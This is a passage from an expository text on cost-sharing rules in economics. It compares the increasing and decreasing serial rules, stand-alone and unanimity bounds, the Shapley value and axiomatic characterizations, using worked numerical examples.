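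With economies of scale, the stand-alone cap gives every agent and every group a reason to join. With congestion, the bill is at least the sum of the stand-alone costs. When it is strictly larger, as in the running example, at least one agent has to pay more than it would alone. Truchon and Téjédo note that not everyone can be expected to cooperate willingly in this case, and that the stand-alone floor matters when the agents have no choice but to share. The unanimity cap then limits how much each of them can lose.

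### Costs that bend both ways

Both bounds can fail when costs have economies of scale over one range and congestion over another. Suppose two agents demand 1 and 3 units, and the total cost C is 0 up to q = 2, rises by 3 per unit to reach 6 at q = 4, and then stays flat.

At the first stage each agent has 1 unit, which costs nothing. The second stage brings the total to 4 units and the cost to 6, which agent 2 pays alone, so the shares are 0 and 6. Agent 2's stand-alone share is C(3) = 3 and its unanimity share is C(6)/2 = 3, so it pays twice the amount of either bound.

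The proof fails at its first step. Agent 2's share changes with agent 1's demand at the rate C'(x_1 + 3) − C'(2x_1). This rate is 3 − 0 = 3 while x_1 is below 1, 0 − 3 = −3 between 1 and 2, and zero above 2. So as agent 1's demand rises from 0 to 3, agent 2's share climbs from 3 to 6, falls back to 3 and stays there. When the cost function is convex throughout or concave throughout, the highest and lowest shares occur at the two ends of this range. Here the share is 3 at both ends, and it peaks between them, at x_1 = 1.

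No other rule could honour the unanimity cap for these demands, because the caps of 0 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2 add up to less than the bill of 6. Unanimity does not work as a floor either. If the agents demand 0 and 2, the bill is zero, but agent 2's floor would be C(4)/2 = 3.

The range of possible demands matters as much as the cost formula. If neither agent could ask for more than 2 units, the total would never exceed 4. Because C is convex from 0 to 4, the theorem would apply, and an agent with 2 units would pay between 0 and 3. When the cost depends on the total quantity, the agents only need to know how the cost curves between nL and nH.

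### Output that depends on a quota

Bogomolnaia and Moulin find all the tight guarantees for one family of functions that are neither supermodular nor submodular. Each of n partners puts in an effort x_i, and the project produces F(z), where F is increasing and z is the kth-highest effort, the highest level that at least k partners reach. Output is submodular if k = 1, since only the highest effort counts, and supermodular if k = n, since only the lowest does. For k strictly between 1 and n it is neither. Because the partners share a benefit, the lower bound on a partner's share protects that partner, and the upper bound protects the others.

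Partner i's unanimity share is F(x_i)/n. With three partners, a quota of two and F(z) = z, the output is the median effort, and the unanimity share can be neither a floor nor a cap on what each partner receives. Efforts of 1, 3 and 6 produce 3, but the unanimity shares add up to 10/3, so there isn't enough output to give every partner at least that share. Efforts of 1, 3 and 3 also produce 3, but the unanimity shares add up to only 7/3, so dividing the whole output gives at least one partner more than that share.

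Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that for quotas from 2 to n − 1 the tight caps are exactly the functions

F(p)/n + (1/k)·max(F(x_i) − F(p), 0),

with one cap for each benchmark effort p between L and H. The tight floors are

F(q)/n − (1/(n−k+1))·max(F(q) − F(x_i), 0),

where q is again a benchmark between L and H.

For the caps, suppose first that the kth-highest effort z is above p. Then at least k partners have an effort of z or more, and each of their caps exceeds F(p)/n by at least (F(z) − F(p))/k. These excesses and the n basic amounts of F(p)/n together cover the output F(z). If z is at or below p, the basic amounts alone are enough. For the floors, n − k + 1 partners have an effort of at most z. When z is below q, the reductions in their floors bring the total down to F(z) or less.

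A group can set p and q to the same benchmark. If p = q = 3 in the median example, a partner with an effort of 3 always receives exactly 1, partners who put in less receive at most 1, and partners who put in more receive at least 1. For efforts of 1, 3 and 6, the first partner receives between 0 and 1, the second exactly 1, and the third between 1 and 2.5.

The serial rule also produces a tight pair of bounds here, the pair with both benchmarks at L. As the rule raises the partners' efforts stage by stage, output grows only while at least k of them are still rising, so no partner receives more than 1/k of any increase above F(L). A partner with effort x_i receives the most, F(L)/n + (F(x_i) − F(L))/k, when exactly k partners have that effort and the others are at L. It receives the least, F(L)/n, when everyone else is at L, and this is its stand-alone share. The stand-alone floor therefore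 still holds, but the cap is higher than the unanimity share. If F(L) = 0, the cap is n/k times the unanimity share, or one and a half times in the median example.

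## Starting from the largest demand instead

The stand-alone share is one of many tight floors for supermodular costs. Another comes from running the serial procedure in reverse, starting from the largest demand. De Frutos proposed the resulting formula for facilities with economies of scale and called it the decreasing serial rule.

Under this rule, the n agents first split equally the cost if everyone had the largest demand. The agent with the largest demand pays this share and drops out. The others lower their demands together to the second-largest level and split the saving equally. This continues until the agent with the smallest demand keeps the last saving alone.

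In the running example, if all three agents asked for 3 units, the total would be 9 units and the cost 81, so agent 3 pays a third of that, 27. Lowering the demands of agents 1 and 2 to 2 units each reduces the cost to 49. They split the saving of 32 equally, so agent 2 pays 27 − 16 = 11. Lowering agent 1's demand to 1 unit reduces the cost to 36, and agent 1 keeps all of this saving of 13. Its share is 11 − 13 = −2, so the other two pay it 2.

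For a general symmetric W, number the agents from the smallest type to the largest, and let V_k be the cost when agents 1 to k all have type x_k and the larger agents keep their own types. Then

share of agent i = V_n/n − (V_n − V_{n−1})/(n − 1) − ... − (V_{i+1} − V_i)/i.

Equal treatment and independence of smaller demands determine this formula, just as equal treatment and independence of larger demands determine the increasing one. The next table shows both rules applied to the demands from the earlier comparison with average cost.

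| Demands | Total cost | Increasing serial shares | Decreasing serial shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 36 | 3, 11, 22 | −2, 11, 27 |
| 2, 2, 3 | 49 | 12, 12, 25 | 11, 11, 27 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 81 | 3, 11, 67 | −23, −4, 108 |

When agent 1 raises its demand from 1 to 2, the cost rises by 13 and agent 1 pays all of it. When agent 3 doubles its demand to 6, the cost rises by 45 but agent 3's bill rises by 81. The bills of agents 1 and 2 fall by a total of 36, because the rule now compares their demands with a demand of 6 units.

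Agent 1 starts with a bill of 27, like everyone else, but earns a credit of 29 for the units it does not ask for, so it receives a payment of 2. Hougaard and Østerdal point out that a concave cost function guarantees non-negative shares, so such payments arise only when marginal cost rises over some range. De Frutos explains that negative shares also exclude the decreasing rule from Moulin and Shenker's result on unique equilibria under convex costs, because Moulin and Shenker do not allow one agent to pay another.

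Two practical difficulties come with the rewards. First, applying the decreasing rule requires knowing the cost of more output than the group produces. It charged agent 3 a third of the cost of 9 units, although the group produced only 6, whereas the increasing rule uses no costs beyond the actual total. Second, someone has to decide who belongs to the group. If agents 2 and 3 share the facility without agent 1, the decreasing rule charges them 7 and 18. If a third person joins and asks for nothing, the total cost stays at 25, but the two users pay 11 and 27, and the newcomer receives 13. Under the increasing rule, the newcomer pays nothing and the other bills stay at 8 and 17.

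### A floor measured from the top

Measuring every type downwards from H turns the decreasing rule into the increasing one and leaves a supermodular cost supermodular, so the earlier proof of the bounds applies again. An agent's share now falls when a larger agent asks for more. The agent therefore pays the most when nobody asks for more than it does, which is again its unanimity share, and the least when everyone else is at H. Bogomolnaia and Moulin write the new floor as

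g_H(x) = W(x, H, ..., H) − ((n−1)/n)·W(H, ..., H).

An agent at H pays 1/n of the cost of serving n agents at H. An agent below H pays that amount minus the full saving from lowering its own type while everyone else stays at H. Replacing H with L in this formula gives the ordinary stand-alone share, g_L.

Suppose that nobody in the running example may ask for more than 3 units. Then g_H(x) = (x + 6)² − 54.

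| Demand | Floor from the bottom, g_L | Increasing serial share | Floor from the top, g_H | Decreasing serial share | Unanimity cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −5 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 22 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

The agent with 3 units knows its bill exactly, whatever the others do, because its floor equals its cap. Under the increasing rule, an agent at L knows its bill exactly, while the agent with 3 units may pay anything from 9 to 27.

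The new floor depends heavily on H, the most each agent may demand. If H is 6, the three floors become −47, −20 and 9. If demand has no limit, the floor disappears, and there is no bound on what the largest users may have to pay the smallest. The floor from the bottom doesn't have this problem, because zero is usually a natural lower limit on demand.

### Why the two floors are extremes

Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that if W is supermodular, the two stand-alone shares, g_L and g_H, are the tight floors that increase least and most, respectively, when an agent's type rises.

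To see why, take an agent of type x and any tight floor g. Because g is tight, there are types for the other agents at which the floors add up to exactly the bill. If the agent's type rises to y, their sum still cannot exceed the bill, so g rises by no more than the cost does. By supermodularity, the cost rises most when the others are all at H, and that increase is g_H(y) − g_H(x). The same argument, starting at y and lowering the type to x, gives the lower limit.

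So among all tight floors, g_L sets the highest minimum for an agent at L and the lowest for an agent at H, while g_H does the reverse. In the running example, where demands lie between 0 and 3, the minimum can be anywhere from −18 to 0 for an agent who asks for nothing, and anywhere from 9 to 27 for an agent who asks for 3 units. For demands in between, another tight floor can set a minimum outside the range between g_L and g_H. For example, the tight floor 12x − 12 gives an agent with 2 units a minimum of 12, while g_L gives 4 and g_H gives 10.

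For submodular costs the two formulas give caps instead. The cap g_L then rises fastest with an agent's type, and g_H rises most slowly.

### Between the extremes

One way to find a compromise is to measure an agent against a mixed group, with some of the others at L and the rest at H. Let c be the list of the n − 1 benchmark types. The guarantee is

g(x) = W(x, c) − (1/n)·[W(c_1, c) + ... + W(c_{n−1}, c)].

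Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that every such mixture is tight when the cost depends on the total quantity and C is convex or concave. With three agents there is only one such mixture, with one benchmark at 0 and the other at H. In the running example with H = 3, it is (x + 3)² − 15, which sets floors of 1, 10 and 21 for the three agents.

The choice can matter a great deal. In one of Bogomolnaia and Moulin's examples, four partners each contribute an effort between 1 and 5, and the project returns the product of the four efforts. The same formulas apply because the product depends on the sum of the efforts' logarithms. Since the partners share a benefit rather than a cost, the floor is the least a partner can receive.

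| Benchmark efforts of the other three | Floor for an effort of 1 | Floor for an effort of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (g_L) | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 1, 1, 5 | −3.75 | 16.25 |
| 1, 5, 5 | −43.75 | 56.25 |
| 5, 5, 5 (g_H) | −343.75 | 156.25 |

Under g_H, one partner with an effort of 1 alongside three who put in 5 must pay 343.75, although the project returns only 125. Each of the other three receives 156.25, the share they would get if all four had put in 5. Under g_L, the same three are guaranteed only 4.25 each. The two mixtures in the middle make both results less extreme.

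A second family of floors uses tangent lines to the unanimity share, plotted as a function of an agent's demand x. In the running example the unanimity share is 3x², and its tangent at a chosen demand a is 6ax − 3a². For three agents with total demand S, these floors add up to the tangent of C at 3a, evaluated at S. Because C is convex, it never lies below its tangent, so the floors never add up to more than the total cost, and they equal it when S = 3a. An agent whose demand is a always pays its unanimity share, since its floor and cap are equal.

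The tangent is tight only if the others can always bring the total to 3a, whatever the agent demands. With demands between 0 and 3, this requires a to be between 1 and 2. The floor 12x − 12 is the tangent at 2. For a below 1, the tight floor follows the tangent up to x = 3a and then continues as x² + 6a², the stand-alone share plus a constant. This floor becomes g_L as a falls to 0, and a similar construction for a above 2 leads to g_H. A group can therefore move gradually from g_L to g_H by choosing which type should know its bill in advance.

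For two agents, Bogomolnaia and Moulin describe every tight floor when W is smooth and strictly supermodular. Each floor corresponds to a function γ that pairs a type with the type of the other agent at which the two floors add up to exactly the bill. The function falls as the type rises, pairs L with H, and pairs exactly one type a with itself. It is also symmetric, so if γ pairs 1 with 2, it pairs 2 with 1. The floor is then

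g(x) = W(a, a)/2 + the integral from a to x of W_1(t, γ(t)) dt,

where W_1 is the marginal cost of raising one's own type. Every such γ gives a tight floor, and γ can jump, so there are infinitely many ways to draw it. In the two-agent version of the running example, with demands from 0 to 3, the pairing γ(t) = 3 − t gives a constant marginal cost of 6 and the floor 6x − 4.5.

Since γ always pairs L with H, the floors of the lowest and highest types add up to W(L, H), which is 9 here. These floors are 0 and 9 under g_L, −4.5 and 13.5 under the straight line, and −9 and 18 under g_H. Raising one therefore lowers the other by the same amount. Bogomolnaia and Moulin could not find a comparable description for three or more agents, where some tight floors, such as (x + 3)² − 15, never reach the cap.

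The mixed benchmarks are the complete answer for any number of agents when costs are modular and are sums of separate terms for the largest type, the second-largest, and so on. The benchmarks can then be any types between L and H. Suppose three people collect parcels at times between 0 and 1, and the cost of keeping the store open is the time from the first arrival to the last. This cost is submodular, and the unanimity floor is zero. Benchmarks of 0.25 and 0.75 cap the bill of anyone who comes between those times at a third of the time between them, or about 0.17. Someone who comes at time 1 may pay up to 0.25 more, because they come 0.25 after the later benchmark.

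### Paying people not to pollute

The difference between the two rules is easiest to judge when consumption does harm. In an example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin, n agents each emit between 0 and 2d units of pollution. The environment absorbs n·d units in total without damage, and each unit beyond that costs 1 to clean up. An agent's unanimity cap is its emissions above d, or zero if it emits less.

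With three agents, d = 1 and emissions of 0, 1 and 2, the total is 3, which does no damage, so the increasing rule charges nobody. Under the decreasing rule, if all three agents emitted 2 units, the cost would be 3, so the heaviest polluter pays 1. Lowering the other two to 1 unit each reduces the cost from 3 to 1, which saves each of them 1 and brings their shares to 0. Lowering the first agent to 0 saves that agent another 1, so the shares are −1, 0 and 1.

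The increasing rule is based on the view that people are responsible only for damage that occurs. As long as the total is harmless, anyone may use the capacity that others leave idle. The decreasing rule treats the environment's capacity as common property that everyone owns equally. Each agent has an allowance of 1 unit, and an agent who emits more must buy the difference from an agent who emits less. Bogomolnaia and Moulin describe the clean agent as selling an unused pollution credit.

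If the second agent also emits 2 units, the total is 4 and the cleaning cost is 1. Under the increasing rule, the charges are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the two polluters split the cleaning cost equally. Under the decreasing rule, the charges are −1, 1 and 1. Each polluter pays for its whole excess over the allowance, and the clean agent receives the money left after the cleaning cost is covered.

A range of tight floors λ(x − 1), with λ from 0 to 1, lies between these positions. An agent pays at least λ per unit of emissions above its allowance and earns at most λ per unit below it. For emissions of 0, 1 and 2, the floors add up to zero, which is the bill, so the shares must be −λ, 0 and λ. A group that cannot agree on who owns the capacity can reduce its disagreement to the choice of λ.

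The case for paying an agent who emits nothing is strongest when that agent gives something up. A type records only how much an agent emits, so the decreasing rule pays the same amount to a factory that eliminated its emissions with filters and to one that was never going to open.

### When larger users make the facility cheaper

De Frutos was considering concave costs, where larger users create most of the savings. She objects that the increasing rule gives the largest savings to the smallest agent, who contributes least to them. Under the decreasing rule, the largest of n agents pays C(n·q)/n for its demand q, as if the others were as large as itself, so smaller users do not hurt it. The next table compares the two rules in her example with a cost of √q.

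| Demand | Cost alone | Increasing serial share | Decreasing serial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| 18 | 4.24 | 2.69 | 2.45 |

Her complaint holds here if savings are measured as a share of stand-alone cost. From smallest to largest, the agents save 42, 40 and 37 per cent under the increasing rule, and 28, 41 and 42 per cent under the decreasing rule. In absolute amounts, the largest agent saves the most under both rules.

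With concave costs, the unanimity share is the lower bound on an agent's bill and g_H is the upper bound. An agent pays the least when nobody demands more than it does, and its bill rises when a larger user's demand grows, even though average cost falls.

This cap can exceed the cost of serving the agent alone. Suppose two agents ask for 0 and 1 units at a cost of √q. The agent who asks for 1 unit pays √2/2, or about 0.71, and the agent who asks for nothing pays the remaining 0.29. If the larger demand is 100 units, the agent who asks for nothing pays 2.93. That agent pays something under every strictly concave cost with C(0) = 0, because the other agent, who asks for q units, pays only C(2q)/2, which is less than C(q).

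De Frutos calls this failure of the stand-alone test the main drawback of her rule. In her example, agents with demands of 50 and 3 units pay 5 and 2.28, although the second agent could serve itself for 1.73. She finds this troubling because economies of scale should make people want to share, but the rule gives some of them a reason to leave by charging them more than their own facility would cost.

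She replies by limiting where the rule applies. It is safe when demands are similar, as when neighbours on a housing estate share a gardener. For two agents and a cost of √q, the smaller agent passes the stand-alone test as long as its demand is at least an eighth of the larger one. Adding agents can also help. If a third agent with 10 units joins the agents with 50 and 3, the smallest agent's bill falls to 1.71, just below its stand-alone cost. *The stand-alone test and decreasing serial cost sharing* (Hougaard and Thorlund-Petersen, 2000) gives general conditions on the shape of the cost function and the spread of demands under which no agent or group of agents pays more than its stand-alone cost.

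De Frutos also considers the test irrelevant when agents cannot produce the good themselves. Electricity generators in Britain and Spain had to use a fixed transmission system, and Uruguayan law required petroleum companies to use the state refinery. These users cannot leave, but that does little to justify charging an agent who wants none of the good, since that agent can abstain without a facility of its own. Charging such an agent makes more sense when its abstention harms the others, as when a person declines a vaccine that would also have protected the neighbours.

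### The axiomatic case and its limits

Hougaard and Østerdal characterize the decreasing rule with axioms similar to those Moulin and Shenker used for the increasing rule. They keep additivity and the requirement that agents pay the unit price when that price is constant, but replace Free Lunch with an axiom they call Plateau Cost. This axiom applies when the cost equals total demand up to some level t and stays flat from there on. With n agents, if n times the largest demand is at least t, the agent with that demand pays t/n. The other agents' payments are found by removing this agent, lowering the plateau by the amount it demanded, applying the rule to the others, and adding the same constant to each of their bills so that the payments cover the cost. The decreasing rule is the only continuous rule that satisfies the three axioms and never charges an agent less than another with a smaller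 demand.

Plateau Cost is much harder to justify than Free Lunch. Suppose each unit costs 1 up to a plateau at 4 units, and three agents ask for 0, 1 and 2 units. The increasing rule and the average-cost rule both charge them 0, 1 and 2. But three agents asking for 2 units each would have reached the plateau, so Plateau Cost requires the largest agent to pay only 4/3. The decreasing rule charges 1/3, 4/3 and 4/3, so the agent who asks for nothing pays 1/3 toward the largest agent's discount, even though the group's 3 units fall short of the plateau.

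The uniqueness result also requires the rule to apply to every non-decreasing cost function. The proof relies on writing a plateau cost as the difference between a linear cost and a convex one, so it fails if the axioms cover only concave costs. Hougaard and Østerdal leave that case open. Someone who wants a rule only for economies of scale may therefore accept all three axioms without having to accept this rule.

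One advantage of the decreasing rule is that it can handle fixed costs. If a facility costs 12 to open and nothing to use, each of three agents pays 4 as soon as any of them uses it. A non-user's bill therefore doesn't jump when they start to use it, whereas it would under the increasing rule. The drawback is again that non-users pay.

In *The a-serial cost sharing rule*, Albizuri and Álvarez-Mozos object instead to the idea that small users should escape the costs that larger demands create. Suppose the first 6 units are free and each further unit costs 1. Two agents ask for 3 units each, and then one raises its demand to 5. The increasing rule charges 2 to the agent that raised its demand and nothing to the other. They question this result because either agent could serve itself for free, so the cost arises only because both are present.

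The decreasing rule drops independence of larger demands, but it also charges 0 and 2. Every rule that honours the unanimity cap must do so, because the caps are C(6)/2 = 0 and C(10)/2 = 2, which add up to exactly the bill. The dual serial rule, which Albizuri and Álvarez-Mozos generalise together with the increasing rule, is different from the decreasing rule and does not honour the cap. It charges the units in reverse order, so that all the agents share the last units first, and each of the two agents pays 1. In the running example, it charges 9, 13 and 14, and the agent with one unit pays three times its unanimity share.

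## Which other rules keep the same promises

With demands of 1, 2 and 3 units and a cost of q², the agents' bills must stay within 1–3, 4–12 and 9–27, where each range runs from the stand-alone floor to the unanimity cap. An equal split charges each agent 12, four times agent 1's cap. It can also charge an agent less than the floor. If agent 3 asks for 6 units instead of 3, each agent pays 27, although serving agent 3 alone would cost 36. The average-cost rule never charges less than the floor when costs are convex, because average cost cannot fall as others join, but its bill of 6 for agent 1 is twice the cap.

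### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide a joint cost. Suppose the agents arrive one at a time and each pays the amount it adds to the cost of serving those already there. An agent's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders of arrival.

In the running example, agent 1 adds 1 to the total cost if it arrives first, 5 if only agent 2 is there before it, 7 if only agent 3 is, and 11 if it arrives last. It comes first in two of the six possible orders and last in two others, so its average payment is (1 + 1 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 11)/6 = 6. The other two agents pay 12 and 18. These are the average-cost bills, so agent 1 again pays more than its cap.

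The two rules agree here only because the cost is quadratic. *Axiomatizations of Game Theoretical Solutions for One-Output Cost Sharing Problems* (Sudhölter, 1998) proves that they coincide for all demands only when the cost function is linear or quadratic. With a cost of q³, the Shapley value charges 40, 74 and 102, and the average-cost rule charges 36, 72 and 108. Agent 1's cap is 9, and the Shapley value exceeds it by even more than with the quadratic cost.

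The Shapley value keeps the stand-alone bound. Under congestion, an agent adds the least cost when it arrives first, so its average added cost over all arrival orders is never below its stand-alone cost. But the Shapley value depends only on the costs of serving groups of actual agents, and the unanimity share often depends on the costs of other quantities. Suppose two agents ask for 1 and 3 units, which cost 0 and 3 to serve separately and 6 to serve together. The Shapley value charges them 1.5 and 4.5. Agent 1's unanimity cap is half the cost of 2 units, a quantity that no group asks for, and the Shapley charge exceeds it in both of the following cases. If the second unit is free, the cap is 0 and the serial rule charges 0 and 6. If it costs 1.5, the cap is 0.75 and the serial rule charges 0.75 and 5.25.

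This dependence on group costs separates the two rules in Sudhölter's axioms. The Shapley value is the only rule that treats equals equally, charges nothing for a zero demand, is additive, and satisfies covariance, which implies that two problems with the same group costs must have the same bills. The serial rule has the first three properties but not covariance, as the example with 1 and 3 units shows.

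### A weighted average of the two bounds

A simple rule, which Bogomolnaia and Moulin call the moving average, implements the same pair of guarantees as the serial rule. Each agent pays a weighted average of its floor and its cap, using the same weight for everyone, set so that the payments add up to the bill.

In the running example, the floors add up to 14, the caps to 42, and the bill is 36. The bill is 22 above the total of the floors, and the total of the caps is 28 above it, so the weight on the cap is 22/28, or about 0.79. Agent 1 pays 1 + (22/28) × 2, or about 2.57.

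| Rule | Agent 1 (1–3) | Agent 2 (4–12) | Agent 3 (9–27) | Bounds it keeps for all convex costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 12 | 12 | 12 | neither |
| Average cost | 6 | 12 | 18 | floor |
| Shapley value | 6 | 12 | 18 | floor |
| Serial | 3 | 11 | 22 | both |
| Weighted average | 2.57 | 10.29 | 23.14 | both |

Other rules also meet the guarantees, but the serial rule is the only one that treats equals equally and satisfies independence of larger demands, meaning that no agent's bill depends on the size of demands larger than their own.

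Under the weighted average, that dependence is odd. If agent 3 raises its demand from 3 to 6, the total cost rises by 45 but agent 3's bill rises by 48. Agent 1's bill falls from 2.57 to 1.98 and agent 2's from 10.29 to 7.90, although the facility has become more congested. Because the floor is x² and the cap is 3x² for this cost function, the rule charges in proportion to the squares of the demands. An agent with a very large demand therefore pays most of the total cost, and the other agents' bills fall towards their floors.

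The weighted average has the advantage of working for any tight pair. With demands limited to 3 units, for example, it can combine the mixed floors of 1, 10 and 21 with the unanimity caps, giving bills of 1.8, 10.8 and 23.4. Bogomolnaia and Moulin suspect that a natural sequence of rules connects the increasing and decreasing serial rules and implements such intermediate floors. They have not found one, and suggest the weighted average in the meantime.

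### Additive rules and rationing

The weighted average is not additive, so agents' bills depend on whether the group splits its costs separately or together. Suppose the facility costs q² to run and cleaning adds 1 for each unit above 3. For cleaning alone, the caps are 0, 1 and 2, which add up to the whole cleaning bill of 3, so agent 1 pays nothing. Agent 1 pays 2.57 in all if the two costs are split separately and 2.61 if they are combined first. The difference is small, but it gives agents a reason to argue about bookkeeping that they would not have under an additive rule.

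Moulin's correspondence between additive rules and rationing methods pairs the serial rule with uniform rationing, average cost with proportional rationing, and the Shapley value with random priority. Under random priority, claimants line up in random order and each takes its full claim while the supply lasts.

This correspondence explains why the Shapley value and average cost agree for q². Under random priority, agent 1's unit is produced first in two of the six orders, third in one, fourth in one and sixth in two, so its average position is 3.5. Under proportional rationing, agent 1 receives a sixth of each of the six units, and the average position is also 3.5. Since the marginal cost of q² rises linearly, agent 1's cost share depends only on this average position.

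An additive rule's rationing method also determines whether the rule keeps the unanimity cap. Suppose the first t units are free and each further unit costs 1. An agent then pays for the part of its demand x_i left unmet when the method rations t units. Its unanimity share is x_i − t/n, or zero if t is larger than n·x_i. So the agent stays within its cap exactly when it receives at least t/n units, or its whole demand if that is smaller. Any convex cost function is a combination of such functions, or a limit of such combinations, so an additive rule that meets this condition for every t keeps the cap for all convex costs.

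Uniform rationing passes the test, but proportional rationing and random priority do not. If 3 units are available for claims of 1, 2 and 3, the last two both give agent 1 half a unit on average, although it claims no more than an equal share of the supply. The stand-alone floor is easier to satisfy. No agent can receive more than the whole supply t, so an agent that claims x_i always pays for at least x_i − t units, which is its stand-alone cost.

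Other methods also work. One gives every agent t/n units or its whole claim, whichever is smaller, and divides the rest in proportion to the unmet claims. The corresponding cost-sharing rule is additive and keeps both bounds for every convex cost, but in the running example it charges 3, 11.47 and 21.53, which differ from the serial shares. So additivity and the two guarantees together do not determine a single rule.

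### What separates average cost from serial sharing

Moulin and Shenker (1994), in *Average Cost Pricing Versus Serial Cost-Sharing*, characterize the average-cost and serial rules using additivity and one other main axiom each. For the average-cost rule, this axiom is monotonicity, which requires that no agent's bill rise if the cost function falls or stays the same at every quantity. Equal split is also additive and monotone, so the characterization also requires that agents pay the unit price when that price is constant. Sudhölter notes that this requirement and monotonicity together characterize the average-cost rule even without additivity.

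At a constant price of 6 per unit, the agents pay 6, 12 and 18. The total for 6 units is 36, the same as when the cost is q². It is also 36 under a third cost function that equals the lower of these two at every quantity. By monotonicity, no agent pays more under the third function than under either of the others. Since all three sets of bills add up to 36, they must be identical, so the agents also pay 6, 12 and 18 when the cost is q².

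The serial rule violates monotonicity. Suppose an improvement makes the first three units free and each further unit costs 12. No quantity costs more than before, because 12(q − 3) never exceeds q², and 6 units still cost 36. But the serial bills change from 3, 11 and 22 to 0, 12 and 24, so agents 2 and 3 would have a reason to oppose the improvement. The Shapley value also violates monotonicity. In Sudhölter's example, two agents ask for 9 and 16 units at a cost of 5√q and pay 10 and 15. If small quantities become cheaper, so that the cost is q up to 25 units, they pay 9 and 16.

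No monotone rule can keep both guarantees. After the improvement, the agents' unanimity caps are 0, 12 and 24. These add up to the total cost of 36, so any rule that satisfies the caps must charge exactly these amounts. The total was also 36 before the improvement, when the cost was q², so a monotone rule would have to charge the same amounts then. Agent 1 would pay 0, which is less than its floor of 1.

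The main axiom for the serial rule is Free Lunch, which applies to an agent if serving n agents with that agent's demand would cost nothing. The agent then pays nothing, and the group can remove it without changing what the others pay. As Téjédo and Truchon restate the result, the other axioms are additivity, the unit price requirement, and fair ranking, under which an agent never pays less than someone with a smaller demand.

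To see how these axioms determine the rule, suppose the first three units cost 1 each and later units are free. Now suppose a second cost function makes the first three units free and charges 1 for each later unit. The two functions add up to a constant price of 1 per unit. Agent 1 pays 1 under the constant price and, by Free Lunch, nothing under the second function, so it pays 1 under the first. By fair ranking, the other two agents pay at least 1 each, and since the bill is 3, all three pay exactly 1.

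The agents must also split each of the first three units equally. By fair ranking, agent 3 pays at least as much as agent 1 for every unit, so if it paid more for one of the three, it would also pay more for the three together. By Free Lunch, agent 1 pays nothing for the later units. The same argument for agents 2 and 3 shows that they split the fourth and fifth units equally, and agent 3 pays for the sixth alone. By additivity, weighting each unit's shares by its marginal cost and adding them up gives the serial bills for any non-decreasing cost function.

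The removal part of Free Lunch excludes the rule that charges 3, 11.47 and 21.53. Under that rule, agent 1 pays nothing when the first three units are free, but agents 2 and 3 split the cost of the fourth unit unequally when agent 1 is in the group and equally when agent 1 is not.

Hougaard and Østerdal point out that this characterization has the same kind of limit as theirs for the decreasing rule. It does not apply when the axioms cover only convex costs, because the proof also uses nonconvex cost functions, such as the one that stays flat after three units.

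Moulin and Shenker's second characterization of average cost uses additivity and a version of consistency. This version requires that if one agent pays its bill and leaves, applying the rule to the remaining agents and the remaining cost does not change their bills. If agent 3 pays its average-cost bill of 18 and leaves, the other two must cover 18 for 3 units, and they pay 6 and 12 as before. If agent 3 instead pays its serial bill of 22, the other two must cover 14, and the serial rule now charges them 1.5 and 12.5 instead of 3 and 11, because the total cost of agent 3's 3 units and 2 more is only 3 above what agent 3 paid. The serial bills stay the same if agent 1 leaves first. Free Lunch requires consistency only for agents who pay nothing.

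All of these axioms take the demands as given, and say nothing about whether agents would ask for efficient amounts under either rule.

### When agents want different goods

When agents want different goods, a rule also has to decide how to compare their demands.

The Dummy axiom requires that an agent whose demand never adds to the cost pays nothing. It rules out charging everyone the same price regardless of what it costs to serve them. Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, note that both the axiom and uniform pricing are in common use. Post offices, for example, charge the same for rural and urban letters despite their different costs, but charge more for international mail.

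Moulin and Vohra show that when demands come in whole units, every additive rule is a mixture of simple ones. Each simple rule raises the demands from zero to their final levels in a fixed sequence of steps and charges the cost of each step to one agent, chosen without regard to the cost function. Under the Dummy axiom, each step raises one agent's demand and that agent pays for it.

The familiar rules differ in the path they follow. The Shapley value serves one agent's whole demand at a time and averages over all orders. Aumann–Shapley pricing raises all demands in proportion, and is the average-cost rule when there is only one good. The serial rule raises all demands at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches its final level.

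Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, characterize the serial path among additive rules that satisfy the Dummy axiom, using two more axioms. Demand monotonicity requires that an agent who asks for more never pays less. The other axiom applies when the goods are identical, and caps agent i's bill at C(n·x_i), the total cost of serving n agents who each demand x_i.

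This cap is n times the unanimity share. In the running example it is 9, 36 and 81 for the three agents, and even the average-cost bills stay well below it. It has to be this loose because the axiom covers all non-decreasing costs, and under economies of scale the unanimity share is not a valid cap. The axiom still excludes some rules because it must hold for every cost function. If the first three units are free, for example, agent 1's cap is zero, and the average-cost rule breaks it. For an additive rule with non-negative bills, the cap is equivalent to Free Lunch without the removal part. Any cost is the sum of a part up to the level C(n·x_i) and a part above it. Agent i pays nothing for the part above and at most C(n·x_i) for the rest.

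This extension's weakness is that it depends on the units of measurement. Suppose that one department wants 2 terabytes of storage, another wants 1 day of computing, and providing a terabytes and b days costs a + b + ab. This formula is symmetric in the two goods, so the ordinary serial rule applies. The departments split equally the cost of 3 for 1 terabyte and 1 day, and the storage department pays 2 more for its second terabyte. The storage department therefore pays 3.5 and the computing department pays 1.5.

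If computing is instead measured in six-hour shifts, the computing department wants 4. When both demands rise at one unit per step, the storage department reaches its 2 terabytes when the computing department has only 2 of its 4 shifts. Both departments pay 2.5. The computing department's bill has risen by 1, although nothing about the facility has changed.

A scale-invariant rule would give the same bills in either case. According to Téjédo and Truchon, Kolpin proved in 1996 that no extension of the serial rule to several goods can be both scale-invariant and additive. A scale-invariant rule must use the cost function itself to compare a terabyte with a day. Construction and maintenance costs may imply different comparisons, and their sum may imply a third, so splitting the two costs separately may not give the same bills as splitting them together.

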